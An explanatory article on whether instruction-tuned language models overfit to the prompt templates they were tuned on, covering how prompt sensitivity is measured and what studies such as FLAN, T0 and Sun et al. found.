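# Overfitting to seen prompt templates in instruction-tuned language models

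## What are instruction tuning, prompt templates and template overfitting?

Instruction tuning trains a language model on many tasks phrased as requests, each paired with the desired response. Developers usually create these requests by inserting examples from existing datasets into a few fixed wordings with slots, called prompt templates. Template overfitting is the hypothesis that a model trained this way partly learns the wordings themselves, so it responds less well to requests that have the same meaning but unfamiliar wording.

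Pretraining adjusts a language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text more accurately. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took a base model with 137 billion parameters, pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia, and trained it further on 62 datasets that they had rewritten as instructions. They named the method instruction tuning and the tuned model FLAN. The further training took less than 2% as many steps as pretraining.

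Even such a small amount of tuning changes a model's behaviour a great deal. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, tested a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on tasks absent from its tuning data. The base model scored 0.051 and the tuned model 0.479 on a 0-to-1 scale of overlap with the reference answer. The untuned Llama models largely failed to follow the prompt's format, so part of the gain comes from following the format rather than from a new skill.

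It is unclear how much instruction tuning teaches a model. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt (2024) trained models on responses without instructions, and the models could then follow instructions. Models tuned on narrow data such as poetry could also write a recipe on request. Hewitt interprets these results to mean that pretraining already gives a model a mapping from instructions to responses, which tuning brings out. The results are evidence against the simplest account of template overfitting, in which a model can handle only the requests it saw in tuning. Tuned models clearly handle many new wordings, but researchers dispute whether they handle them as well as the wordings used in tuning.

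### How a template turns a dataset into tuning data

Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) introduced the other founding collection of instruction data in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* and used it to train the model T0. They define a template as a function that turns the fields of one dataset example into an input text, which the model receives, and a target text, which it should produce. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, writes this as *T*(*X*, *Y*) = (*x*, *y*), where *X* is the raw input, *Y* the label, *x* the written-out instruction and *y* the expected response. Tuning then adjusts the parameters to make *y* more probable given *x* by minimizing the cross-entropy, the average of −log *p* over the tokens of the target.

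Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. Each example in a dataset for this task has a premise, a hypothesis and a label: 0 if the premise implies the hypothesis, 1 if it neither implies nor contradicts it, and 2 if it contradicts it. For example, the premise might be "the ferry was empty when it sank", the hypothesis "passengers were aboard the ferry when it sank", and the label 2. Three templates could turn this example into text as follows.

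| Template | Answer words for labels 0, 1, 2 | Input text | Target text |
|---|---|---|---|
| If {premise} is true, is it also true that {hypothesis}? | yes, maybe, no | If the ferry was empty when it sank is true, is it also true that passengers were aboard the ferry when it sank? | no |
| {premise}. Question: {hypothesis}. True, False or Neither? | True, Neither, False | the ferry was empty when it sank. Question: passengers were aboard the ferry when it sank. True, False or Neither? | False |
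| Claim: {hypothesis}. Evidence: {premise}. Does the evidence support the claim, leave it open or contradict it? | support, leave open, contradict | Claim: passengers were aboard the ferry when it sank. Evidence: the ferry was empty when it sank. Does the evidence support the claim, leave it open or contradict it? | contradict |

The if-question comes from Webson and colleagues, and its grammar is awkward, as it tends to be when software pastes a whole sentence into a slot. The true-or-false wording adds a third answer to a two-answer version that their collection borrows from the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model. The claim-and-evidence wording is invented and was added because it puts the hypothesis first.

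Only the two dataset sentences and the relation between them stay the same across the rows of the table. The fixed words around the sentences, the order of the fields and the correct answer string all change. The model receives text instead of the label 2, and the answer "no", which gives a low loss under the if-question, is wrong under the other two templates.

Suppose developers tune a model on ten thousand such examples, all written as if-questions. The model can lower its training loss by getting better at judging whether one sentence implies another. It can also do so by learning that an input that starts with "If" and contains "is it also true that" calls for "yes", "maybe" or "no". Because the wording never changes, the training loss does not show which of the two the model has learned. When a user phrases the same question as a claim with evidence, only the ability to judge implication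 still helps. Template overfitting is the drop in performance that occurs because the model relied on the original wording.

Developers can tune a model on several templates in more than one way. For FLAN, Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each dataset and formatted each example with one of them, chosen at random. In the multi-template tuning that Sadrieh defines, every example appears in every selected template, so 10,000 examples and ten templates yield 100,000 training pairs. Up to three of FLAN's ten templates per dataset turn the task around, for instance by asking for a film review where the dataset asks whether a review is favourable, and T0's collection includes similar ones. Score changes on such templates are weak evidence about the effect of wording, and before measuring anything, Sadrieh discarded the templates that changed a dataset's task.

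### Where the worry came from

The people who built the first collections expected this problem. Earlier work had often cast many datasets into one prompt format, and Webson and colleagues remarked that models trained this way typically do not generalize to new prompts. They wanted a model that was robust to prompt format, so they put out an open call for templates and asked contributors to vary their style. They gathered 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets from 36 people at 24 institutions. One template for spotting duplicate questions is written as if by a Quora administrator who wants to know whether two posts can be merged. Wei and colleagues explicitly wrote that their ten templates per task were meant to "mitigate overfitting to any particular template". Both groups then tested the effect of varying the number of templates, and found that using more gave almost no gain for FLAN but improved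 T0.

Those two models are now dated, but their method is still in use. In 2026, Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on T0's template collection.

### Three kinds of generalization

Studies of tuned models report results on "unseen" data, and the word covers three different situations.

A model may be tested on new examples in templates it saw during tuning. The ferry sentences are new, but the if-question is the one from tuning. Sadrieh's validation split tests this case, reusing the datasets, tasks and templates of the tuning data and holding out only examples. Developers routinely rely on such a split to detect ordinary overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples. Such a split cannot detect template overfitting, because a model that has learned the template along with the task will still do well.

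The template overfitting hypothesis concerns how a model handles a seen task in an unseen template. For example, a model may be tuned on thousands of inference examples phrased as if-questions, then tested on new ones phrased as claims with evidence. "Unseen" means absent from the tuning data, since similar wording may well have occurred in the pretraining text. If a developer keeps the tuning data private, outsiders cannot tell which templates were used in tuning.

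A held-out task is one from which no dataset appeared in tuning. Its templates are also new to the model, because a tuning set without inference datasets would not include templates for them. Wei and colleagues counted a dataset as unseen only if the tuning data contained nothing from any group of tasks to which it belongs, and they trained a separate model for each group they tested. Which tasks count as separate is still partly a matter of judgement. When they tested inference, Wei and colleagues removed paraphrase datasets from the tuning data because they considered the two tasks too alike. Webson and colleagues kept them in, arguing that paraphrase is a different task because it requires implication in both directions.

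Much of the literature switches between these situations without saying so. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) sorts tuned models into those meant to generalize to unseen tasks, such as T0 and FLAN, and those meant to generalize to unseen instructions, such as Alpaca. A score on a held-out task is good evidence of how broad a model's abilities are, but poor evidence about template overfitting. If a model does well on Sadrieh's validation split and badly on the test split, which consists of unseen tasks with their own templates, the drop could come from the new task, the new wording or both.

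### Three strengths of the hypothesis

The weakest version, the gap claim, is that tuned models do worse on unseen templates than on seen ones. To test it, an experimenter runs one model on one task with the same examples, written once in templates from the tuning data and once in templates from outside it. *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models* (2023) criticizes earlier comparisons for not keeping the input examples fixed, which means a lower score on unseen templates might only reflect harder examples. The templates can also differ in difficulty. The experimenter can check for this by scoring the base model on the same wordings, or by tuning a second model with the roles reversed, so that each wording is seen for one model and unseen for the other.

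The cause claim is that the narrowness of the tuning templates produces the gap. A gap alone does not establish this, because practice on a wording might improve performance only on that wording, in which case a wider set of templates would not help with the wordings still left out. Testing the claim requires tuning the same base model on the same examples, once with few templates and once with many, and comparing the resulting models on wordings that neither has seen. The comparison also has to account for the amount of training, because a model that gets every example in ten templates takes ten times as many training steps as one that gets each example in a single template. Sadrieh and Štefánik addressed this by training their single-template baseline for five passes over the data, and it still performed worse than the multi-template models.

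The main-explanation claim, the strongest, is that template overfitting accounts for most of the prompt sensitivity of tuned models. Prompt sensitivity is any change in a model's answers or accuracy when the wording changes but the meaning does not, whatever the cause. To support the claim, one has to show that little sensitivity remains after tuning on broader templates, not just that they help. The evidence so far is unfavourable. In Sadrieh and Štefánik's experiments, the gap between the best and worst templates remained at 40–57% of performance under every training method they tried, including tuning on all the available templates. This does not quite refute the claim, because they measured the gap on held-out tasks and had at most 15 templates per dataset, and a far larger collection might shrink it further.

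### Sensitivity that tuning templates cannot explain

Models that never saw tuning templates can also be sensitive to the choice of prompt, which complicates the claim that template overfitting is the main explanation. Webson and colleagues gave the base version of GPT-3 ten prompts for RTE, an inference dataset with two possible answers. The prompt that GPT-3's developers had published scored 58.8%, while the other nine gave results close to random guessing, with a median of 52.96%. The difference is modest and comes from a single dataset, but instruction tuning cannot have caused it. Wei and colleagues suggest a plausible cause, which is that base models may struggle with prompts that do not resemble the format of their pretraining text. If so, something like template overfitting also happens in pretraining, although nobody chose the templates.

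Some of the measured sensitivity to prompt wording comes from flawed templates. Sadrieh found one, for a dataset of question types, that asks what the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" is asking for and expects the answer "other location". A model that hasn't seen the dataset's list of categories can't know to answer with those words, however well it follows instructions. Including such a template in a test makes every model look more sensitive to wording than it is.

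One way to isolate the effect of tuning is to compare a tuned model with its base model. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) does this with an index of how much a model's behaviour shifts when a prompt is changed but its intent is preserved. Conventionally tuned models were the least sensitive in only 1 of 15 combinations, and they were often more sensitive than their base models. Llama-3-8B showed this pattern on every tuning dataset. Tuning can evidently add sensitivity, as template overfitting would predict. But the index also covers spelling errors and format changes, and sensitivity in the same experiments depended on how heavily the training loss weighted prompt and response tokens. A rise in sensitivity after tuning is therefore consistent with template overfitting but not specific to it.

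## How is sensitivity to prompt wording measured?

Every measure of sensitivity to wording starts from the same grid of scores. The experimenter puts each example of a dataset into each of several templates, runs the model on all of them, and records a score *s*(*j*, *l*) between 0 and 1 for example *j* in template *l*. The average over examples, *A*(*l*), is the model's accuracy with template *l*. The measures differ in what they average and what they compare, so the same model can look stable under one measure and erratic under another.

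### Comparing templates over a whole dataset

Only one of the common measures takes account of what was in the tuning data:

seen–unseen difference = mean of *A*(*l*) over seen templates − mean of *A*(*l*) over unseen templates

A higher score on seen templates than on unseen ones supports the claim of template overfitting if part of the difference remains after subtracting the base model's difference on the same templates. For example, if a tuned model scores 80% on seen templates and 70% on unseen ones, while its base model scores 45% and 41%, the raw difference is 10 points and the corrected difference is 6. The measures below don't require knowledge of the tuning data. They capture prompt sensitivity from any cause, so they provide evidence about template overfitting only when an experimenter compares models tuned on different templates.

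For T0, Webson and colleagues reported the median of *A*(*l*) over all of a dataset's templates, together with the interquartile range:

interquartile range = *Q*3 − *Q*1

A quarter of the templates have accuracies below *Q*1, and three quarters have accuracies below *Q*3. The median is reported instead of the best template's accuracy because choosing the best template on the evaluation data would leak information about the held-out tasks into the result.

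The interquartile range ignores the top and bottom quarters of the templates, so a single disastrous wording may not affect it. It can also be small because the model does poorly with almost every prompt. On RTE, GPT-3 did little better than guess with nine of ten prompts, and its interquartile range was only 1.28 points. The range can widen even when a model improves. When Webson and colleagues tuned on more datasets, performance on ANLI improved with some prompts but stayed poor with others, so the spread grew. The interquartile range is therefore hard to interpret without the median.

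The best-to-worst gap uses the extremes instead:

best-to-worst gap = max *A*(*l*) − min *A*(*l*)

This measure shows how much performance a user could lose by choosing the wrong wording for a whole dataset. It can't show whether the model answers any particular question consistently.

### Comparing templates on each example

The accuracy gap between the best and worst templates can hide sensitivity to wording. Suppose a model answers four questions under two templates, and under each template it gets right exactly the two questions it gets wrong under the other. Accuracy is 50% with both templates, so the gap is zero, even though switching templates changes whether the model is right on every question.

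| | Template A | Template B | Best minus worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

Both templates score 50%, so the best-to-worst gap is 0. Yet the wording decides whether the model gets each question right. Sadrieh measures this kind of instability by comparing templates within each example first and averaging over examples afterwards. Local variance is the average, over examples, of

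*v*(*j*) = (1/*k*) Σ (*s*(*j*, *l*) − *s̄*(*j*))²

where *k* is the number of templates, the sum runs over them, and *s̄*(*j*) is the average score on example *j*. In the table every question has scores of 1 and 0 around an average of 0.5, so *v*(*j*) = (0.25 + 0.25)/2 = 0.25.

A question that the model gets wrong in every wording has a variance of zero, which makes a weak model look robust. Adding four such questions to the table halves local variance from 0.25 to 0.125, although the model is no more consistent on the original four. Sadrieh therefore also averages over only the solvable examples, which the model answers correctly under at least one template. This solvable-only local variance stays at 0.25.

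Local variance has a blind spot of its own. If template A were right on all four questions and template B on none, local variance would again be 0.25, but the problem would now be one bad template, and a user could fix it by dropping template B. The interaction fraction separates the two cases:

interaction fraction = 1 − (best-to-worst gap) / (per-example span)

The per-example span is the average over examples of max *s*(*j*, *l*) − min *s*(*j*, *l*), shown in the "best minus worst" column of the table. The best-to-worst gap can't exceed this span, because no template's average score can be above the average of the best scores on each example or below the average of the worst. In the table, the gap is 0 and the span is 1, so the fraction is 1 − 0/1 = 1, and all of the instability comes from the pairing of template and question. If one template scored 1 on every question and the other scored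 0, the fraction would be 1 − 1/1 = 0.

Sadrieh computed the fraction of the per-example span that a study misses when it reports only the best and worst templates. Across 11 held-out datasets and four tuned models, averaged over several training methods, the fraction was 54%. The thesis also describes this figure as a share of variance, but the formula divides one span by another.

The fraction varies widely around the average from one dataset to another. It is above 70% for Word-in-Context (WiC), which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and for all three rounds of the inference dataset ANLI. It is only 15% for HellaSwag, a sentence-completion dataset, because a few of its templates do badly on nearly every example. The larger model in each family had a lower fraction than the smaller one, with 53% against 57% for Llama and 41% against 66% for Qwen.

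Sadrieh picked out six questions from COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, on which a tuned one-billion-parameter Llama model was least consistent. One asked why someone's view of a cinema screen was blocked. The model chose the tall person sitting in front under three of the seven templates and the couple whispering behind under the other four. It answered each of the six questions correctly under three or four templates, so the per-example span was 1. It got five questions right under the best template and two under the worst, a gap of 0.5, which makes the interaction fraction 0.5. Because these were the least stable cases, they don't show how common such flips are, but they do show that no single template was responsible.

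A high interaction fraction can also arise from guessing. If a model tossed a coin for each of WiC's 638 questions under each of its nine templates, nearly every question would get at least one right and one wrong answer. The per-example span would then be close to 1, while the nine template averages would differ by only about 6 points from best to worst, giving an interaction fraction of about 94%. For Qwen3-0.6B on WiC it was 93%. This does not prove that the model was guessing, but a fraction this high could come from either a model that understands some wordings of a question or one that has no stable answer to it.

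### How the scoring method changes the result

All these measures depend on how answers are scored. Rank classification, which Webson and colleagues used, takes the answer from a list of allowed answers that the model gives the highest probability. Rouge-L compares the model's text with the reference answer by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. The score usually combines the share of the model's text that this sequence makes up with the share of the reference that it covers.

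Both methods can misjudge a correct answer. In the ferry example, the expected answer to the if-question is "no". If the model writes "no, there were no passengers", only one of the five words matches, and the Rouge-L score is 0.33. Sadrieh counts an example as solvable only if some answer to it scores at least 0.375, so this correct reply would not qualify. Rank classification avoids this problem because the model doesn't write an answer. But Webson and colleagues did not correct the probabilities for length, and longer answers tend to get lower ones. If "leave open" consists of two tokens with a probability of 0.4 each, its total is 0.16, and it ranks below a one-token "contradict" at 0.2. A template that calls the same label "unclear" could change which answer ranks first.

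Sadrieh scored the same tuned models both ways on held-out tasks. The figures below are for models tuned with one template per dataset.

| Model | Best-to-worst gap, Rouge-L | Best-to-worst gap, rank classification | Solvable-only local variance, Rouge-L | Solvable-only local variance, rank classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.362 | 0.142 | 0.149 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.236 | 0.194 | 0.036 | 0.165 |
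| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.255 | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.065 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.277 | 0.073 | 0.033 | 0.059 |

The best-to-worst gap is smaller under rank classification than under Rouge-L for every model, and for Qwen3 8B it is about a quarter as large. Sadrieh and Štefánik prefer Rouge-L for this reason. Deployed models have to write their answers without a list of options. Under rank classification, the correct option only needs to score slightly higher than the others, so large changes in what the model would write can go unnoticed.

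Solvable-only local variance instead rises under rank classification for three of the four models, most sharply for Llama 3.1 8B. This is partly because rank classification scores every answer 0 or 1, so no partial credit reduces the variance when an answer flips between right and wrong. The stricter definition of a solved example matters less. When Sadrieh required a perfect Rouge-L score as well, the variance for Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 0.036 to 0.051. Rank classification therefore makes the templates look more alike, but it doesn't make models look more stable in general.

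Sadrieh also argues that capable models score too close to the maximum under rank classification for it to distinguish training methods. On Qwen3 8B, all the methods that Sadrieh and Štefánik compared did score within 0.3 points of one another, but their average accuracy was only about 50%. It is more likely that tuning hardly changed how this model ranks the options.

### Is sensitivity an artefact of rigid scoring?

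Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity arises because rigid scoring rejects correct answers in unexpected wording. They tested seven instruction-tuned models from 2024 and early 2025 on six benchmarks, each with 12 templates that GPT-4o had paraphrased. They scored the answers both with conventional rules and with a judge, a second language model that was given the question, the reference answer and the response and decided whether the meanings matched.

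The two scoring methods differed most for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Scoring the options by probability gave accuracies from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 0.005 for the judge. The judge also made the ranking of models more stable. Across pairs of templates, the rank correlation among the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92, although it reached only 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a harder science benchmark. On mathematics problems, a conventional scorer that recognized equivalent expressions was already about as stable as the judge, which fits the argument that crude scoring rules cause the sensitivity to wording.

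Hua and colleagues also give Gemma-2's accuracy range under the judge as 0.17, which is probably a misprint for 0.017. Twelve values with a range of 0.17 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.035, but the paper reports a smaller one, which its detailed results support.

A more serious problem is that they measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of accuracy across templates. Like the best-to-worst gap, this averages over questions first, so it can hide changes on individual questions. In their human check, annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Overall, 73% of the questions got the same verdict under every template, and on GPQA Diamond 52% did. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge the figure was 86%. Its average accuracy barely changed when scored by the judge, but it still switched between right and wrong on 7 of the 50 questions.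 These figures count questions that a model got wrong under every template as consistent, so excluding them would raise the share that switched.

Hua and colleagues interpret the same data as evidence of stability, since the statistical agreement between templates was above 0.6 on every benchmark. That is reasonable for a benchmark designer who wants an average score that does not depend on the wording. But for a user who asks a question once, a 27% chance that some paraphrase would have changed the verdict matters. The COPA flips above are real changes in the model's answers rather than scoring artefacts, because the model always wrote out one of the two options, and a lenient judge would have recorded the same changes.

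Probability scoring widened the differences between templates for Hua and colleagues and narrowed them for Sadrieh, but they compared it with different scoring methods. It is stricter than a judge that accepts any phrasing and more lenient than Rouge-L, which penalizes most departures from the reference. The models, datasets and templates also differed, so the results can't be placed on one scale. The safest design is to score the same outputs in more than one way and report flips on individual questions alongside the averages.

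### Templates that are not equivalent

Flawed templates are common in template collections and make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. Sadrieh removed them, along with templates that no longer fit the current version of their dataset. This reduced TREC, a question-type dataset, from 18 templates to 5 and HellaSwag from 11 to 5. Some of the HellaSwag templates had turned sentence completion into topic classification. They measured a different ability and would have brought a task from the tuning data into a test of held-out tasks.

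It is harder to decide whether differences caused by answer words should count as sensitivity to wording. A template that expects "yes" and one that expects "True" require the same judgement, but a model may know the answer and use the wrong label for it. Sadrieh also scored the models on the largest group of templates in each dataset that share exactly the same target text. For the Llama 3.2 1B model in the table above, the best-to-worst gap under Rouge-L fell from 0.362 to 0.106, and for Qwen3 8B from 0.277 to 0.136. Some of that drop would be expected whatever the answer words, because the shared-answer groups are smaller (8 templates instead of 15 for ANLI) and the gap tends to shrink with fewer templates. Comparing them with random groups of the same size and mixed answer words would show how much the answer words contribute.

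### The worst of many templates

A test on few examples can produce a large gap between the best and worst templates even if all the templates are equally good. CB, an inference dataset, has 56 test examples and 15 templates. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly under any template, independently each time. Its measured accuracy with one template then has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 56), or about 6.5 points. The expected gap between the best and worst of the 15 templates is about 3.5 times that, or 23 points. The table applies the same calculation to other datasets in the test collection.

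| Dataset | Examples | Templates | Expected best-to-worst gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 56 | 15 | 23 points |
| COPA | 100 | 7 | 13 points |
| ANLI, round 1 | 1,000 | 15 | 5 points |
| HellaSwag | 10,003 | 5 | 1 point |

With only two templates, the expected gap on CB would be 7 points. The chance gap is smaller for real templates, because they share their examples and a hard question tends to be hard in every wording. If half of the variation in scores came from this shared difficulty, the expected gap on CB with the larger set of templates would be about 16 points. That is still large next to many of the gaps that studies report. Averaging over datasets does not remove it, because every dataset's gap is biased upwards, and Sadrieh weights CB and HellaSwag equally when averaging.

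The same bias lowers the interaction fraction because it inflates the gap that the formula subtracts. CB's fraction averages 34% across the four models, compared with more than 70% for each round of ANLI, which has the same task and number of templates but at least 1,000 examples. Sample size may account for part of that difference.

An experimenter can avoid the problem by choosing the best and worst templates on one half of the examples and measuring the gap between them on the other half. If the templates are equally good, the expected gap on the second half is zero. The interquartile range is less affected by the problem because the quartiles, unlike the extremes, do not keep moving apart as templates are added.

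## Do instruction-tuned models do worse on wordings absent from their tuning data?

Instruction-tuned models from 2022 and 2023 were less accurate, on average, on instructions that were not in their tuning data. The loss was usually a few percentage points, and a handful of datasets accounted for most of it. The loss is hard to attribute to unfamiliar wording, because the unseen instructions also differed from the seen ones in other ways.

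### Seen instructions against newly written ones

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, directly compared instruction wordings that appeared in the models' tuning data with wordings that did not. They tested five models with public tuning data. Two were versions of Flan-T5 (Google's T5 tuned on an enlarged FLAN collection), one was T0++ (a version of T0 tuned on more datasets), and two were versions of Alpaca (Meta's LLaMA tuned on about 52,000 instruction-response pairs).

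Sun and colleagues collected the seen instructions by searching each tuning collection by hand for wordings that fit one of three task types: multiple-choice question answering, binary classification, and classification into more than two categories. They found 50, 18 and 35 of these, respectively, in the Flan collection and fewer in the other two collections. These instructions were generic, so the same ones were used for every test task of a given type.

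To get unseen instructions, they recruited 36 graduate students in language processing, who wrote 319. Each student received 10 to 15 assignments, some for prompts with worked examples and some without, and was asked to spend no more than half an hour on them. The main comparison used 160 of the instructions. Twenty were for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and ten were for each of 14 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a small selection from a large collaborative benchmark. The models answered by rank classification.

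The table shows how many percentage points each model lost when the students' instructions replaced the seen ones. A negative number means the model did better with the students' instructions.

| Model | MMLU | BIG-bench question answering | BIG-bench binary classification | BIG-bench multi-class classification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | 0.6 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5-11B | 0.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
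| T0++ 11B | −0.2 | −0.7 | 11.4 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 15.7 | 5.6 |
| Alpaca-13B | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 14.0 | 5.2 |

The overall drops in Sun and colleagues' table average 3.8 points, but their text puts the average loss at "over five points" and the loss for Flan-T5-11B at 6.9. The version they submitted to ICLR 2024 has the same discrepancy, and the abstract published at the conference gives no size for the loss. The table's figures are more reliable because the results for individual datasets support them. Recalculating the overall drop for Flan-T5-11B from those results gives about 2.1 points, close to the table's 2.2 and far from 6.9. In the table, only the Alpaca models lost more than five points.

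The conference submission adds a paired t-test across datasets for each model. The performance loss was significant at the 5% level for every model except T0++.

### A few datasets produce most of the gap

The overall figure is a plain average of the four columns, so the 57 subjects of MMLU count as much as the two datasets in multi-class classification. One of those two is VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset with three possible answers. On VitaminC, Alpaca-7B fell from 51.4% with seen instructions to 18.1% with the students' instructions, and Alpaca-13B fell from 54.9% to 23.6%. On the other dataset, which asks what language a sentence is in, both models did slightly better with the students' instructions. Without VitaminC, the overall drop would be about 1.3 points for Alpaca-7B and 0.9 for Alpaca-13B.

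T0++ shows the same pattern on a different dataset. On Winowhy, a binary task about explanations for the answers to pronoun puzzles, it scored 99.6% with seen instructions and 60.9% with the students' instructions. None of the other models scored above 77% with either set of instructions, so the 99.6% is suspicious, and T0++ may have been tuned on very similar questions. Without Winowhy, T0++'s overall drop would be about 0.5 points.

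Testing all five models on 14 BIG-bench datasets gives 70 comparisons. The models scored lower with the students' instructions in 45 of them, higher in 24 and the same in one. The mean drop was 3.6 points, but the median was just over one point. Sun and colleagues call the degradation consistent, which is accurate for the averages by model but less so for individual datasets.

Performance also varied much more across the students' instructions than across the seen ones. When Flan-T5-11B matched computer programs to descriptions of what they do, its average fell from 83.6% to 72.9%, and the standard deviation across instructions rose from 1.7 to 22.2 points. Nine instructions at 80% and one at 10% would produce almost exactly this mean and spread. The mean alone doesn't show whether performance fell moderately under every new wording or collapsed under one or two. A median over the ten instructions,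 like the one Webson and colleagues reported for T0, would have helped.

Sun and colleagues also tested summarization, including two datasets of news articles that were in the Flan and T0 tuning data. This is a closer test of template overfitting, because the models had been trained on the task itself. ROUGE-2 measures how many two-word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary. By this metric, Flan-T5-3B lost 9.1 points on CNN/DailyMail with the students' instructions, Flan-T5-11B lost 1.6 and T0 lost 0.1. On XSum, none of the three lost more than 0.4. Flan-T5-3B's BERTScore, which compares meaning rather than exact words, was 95.3 on CNN/DailyMail with both sets of instructions. The students' instructions may therefore have changed the words of the summaries more than their content, although BERTScore hardly varied between any of the models in the study.

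### Wrong but seen instructions

Sun and colleagues then tested how much a model depends on having seen an instruction before. They gave Flan-T5-11B six kinds of instruction on seven BIG-bench datasets, and later repeated the test with the 3B model. The table shows the average accuracy in per cent.

| Instruction | In the tuning data? | Flan-T5-11B | Flan-T5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the most similar tuning task | yes | 60.5 | 58.1 |
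| From a different task with the same output format | yes | 57.4 | 52.2 |
| Written by the students | no | 56.8 | 55.3 |
| Written by the designer of the test task | no | 56.4 | 44.2 |
| From the most similar tuning task, with a negation added | no | 30.0 | 48.3 |
| An irrelevant sentence | no | 39.3 | 30.6 |

They concluded that a wrong instruction from the tuning data works better than a correct one from outside it. The evidence for this ranking is weak. With the 11B model, the wrong instruction was ahead by 0.6 points and did better on four of the seven datasets, but scores varied by about 2 points from one instruction to another. With the 3B model, the students' instructions were ahead by 3.1 points.

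A wrong instruction lowered the 11B model's score by only about 3 points compared with the most similar seen instruction. This is partly because Sun and colleagues took the wrong instructions from tasks of the same general type with the same kind of output. For identifying languages, for example, they used an instruction to name the category that four words belong to. The model also still received the test question, and it could often infer the task from the input. On a dataset about unusual word combinations, Flan-T5-11B scored 63.7% even after the irrelevant sentence, compared with 78.0% after the most similar seen instruction.

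The negated instructions are evidence against a strong form of template overfitting. A model that follows a negated instruction should avoid the right answer, so its accuracy should fall. The negated wording was nearly identical to one from the tuning data, so a model that only recognized familiar phrases would have kept answering as before. Instead, Flan-T5-11B's accuracy halved. The 3B model lost only about 10 points, which suggests that the instruction's meaning had less effect on its answers.

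### Model size and distance from seen instructions

Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison on Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters and found that the gap between seen and new wordings did not shrink with size. They later added Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model tuned on the same kind of data. The question-answering gap stayed between 3.0 and 3.4 points from 770 million to 20 billion parameters, and the MMLU gap never exceeded 0.6 points.

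The classification gaps were less stable. Averaged over the four types of test, the gap was about 1 point at 250 million parameters, 4 points at 770 million, 3.1 at 3 billion, 2.2 at 11 billion and 1.5 at 20 billion. The gap was small for the smallest models partly because they had little accuracy to lose. The 80-million-parameter model scored 29.4% on MMLU with seen instructions, and guessing among four options would score about 25%. The gap may shrink above 3 billion parameters, but this is uncertain because most classification results have standard deviations of several points.

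Model size had almost no relationship with the gap between scores on seen and unseen wordings, explaining 0.2% of the variation in a regression (p = 0.087). The reported slope is positive, which means the gap grew with model size if Sun and colleagues subtracted unseen from seen scores, as they describe. They instead interpret the result as a very slight improvement with scale.

They also looked for a mechanism inside Flan-T5-11B. For each prompt, they recorded the state of the model's second-to-last layer as it produced the first token of its answer. They then measured the distance from the state under each unseen instruction to the nearest state under a seen one. The average distance was 19.8 for MMLU, where accuracy fell by 0.5 points, and 37.9 for BIG-bench question answering, where accuracy fell by 3.4 points. The two classification types fell in between on both measures. Across individual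 results the relationship was weak. Each additional unit of distance went with about 0.2% more loss of accuracy, which was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.08).

Even a stronger correlation would be hard to interpret, because the model's internal state at the first answer token reflects the answer it is about to give as well as the instruction it has read. An instruction that asks for a full sentence puts the model in a different state from one that asks for a letter, whether or not either wording was in the tuning data. Sun and colleagues nevertheless designed their remedy, a form of consistency training, to bring these states closer together.

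### Damaged instructions and worked examples

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, altered the instructions themselves. They used T5 models tuned on 1,462 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, where a paragraph written for human annotators defines each task. They tested the models on 154 held-out tasks, giving the definition either alone or followed by two worked examples. The table shows average accuracy over the six categories of English tasks scored by exact match.

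| Change to the task definition | Definition alone | Definition and two examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 52.6 |
| Sentences in a different order | 38.2 | 51.7 |
| Five to ten words replaced | 35.6 | 50.5 |
| Common words such as "the" deleted | 31.6 | 51.0 |
| All words in random order | 12.2 | 49.1 |
| Definition of a randomly chosen other task | 1 to 3 (five categories) | 40.1 |

When the definition stood alone, the models depended on it heavily. Scrambling its words lowered performance by about 28 points, and replacing it with another task's definition reduced accuracy to almost nothing. Wrong instructions hurt Flan-T5 much less, and the choice of wrong instruction probably explains part of the difference. Gu and colleagues picked another task at random, so its answers could have a completely different form.

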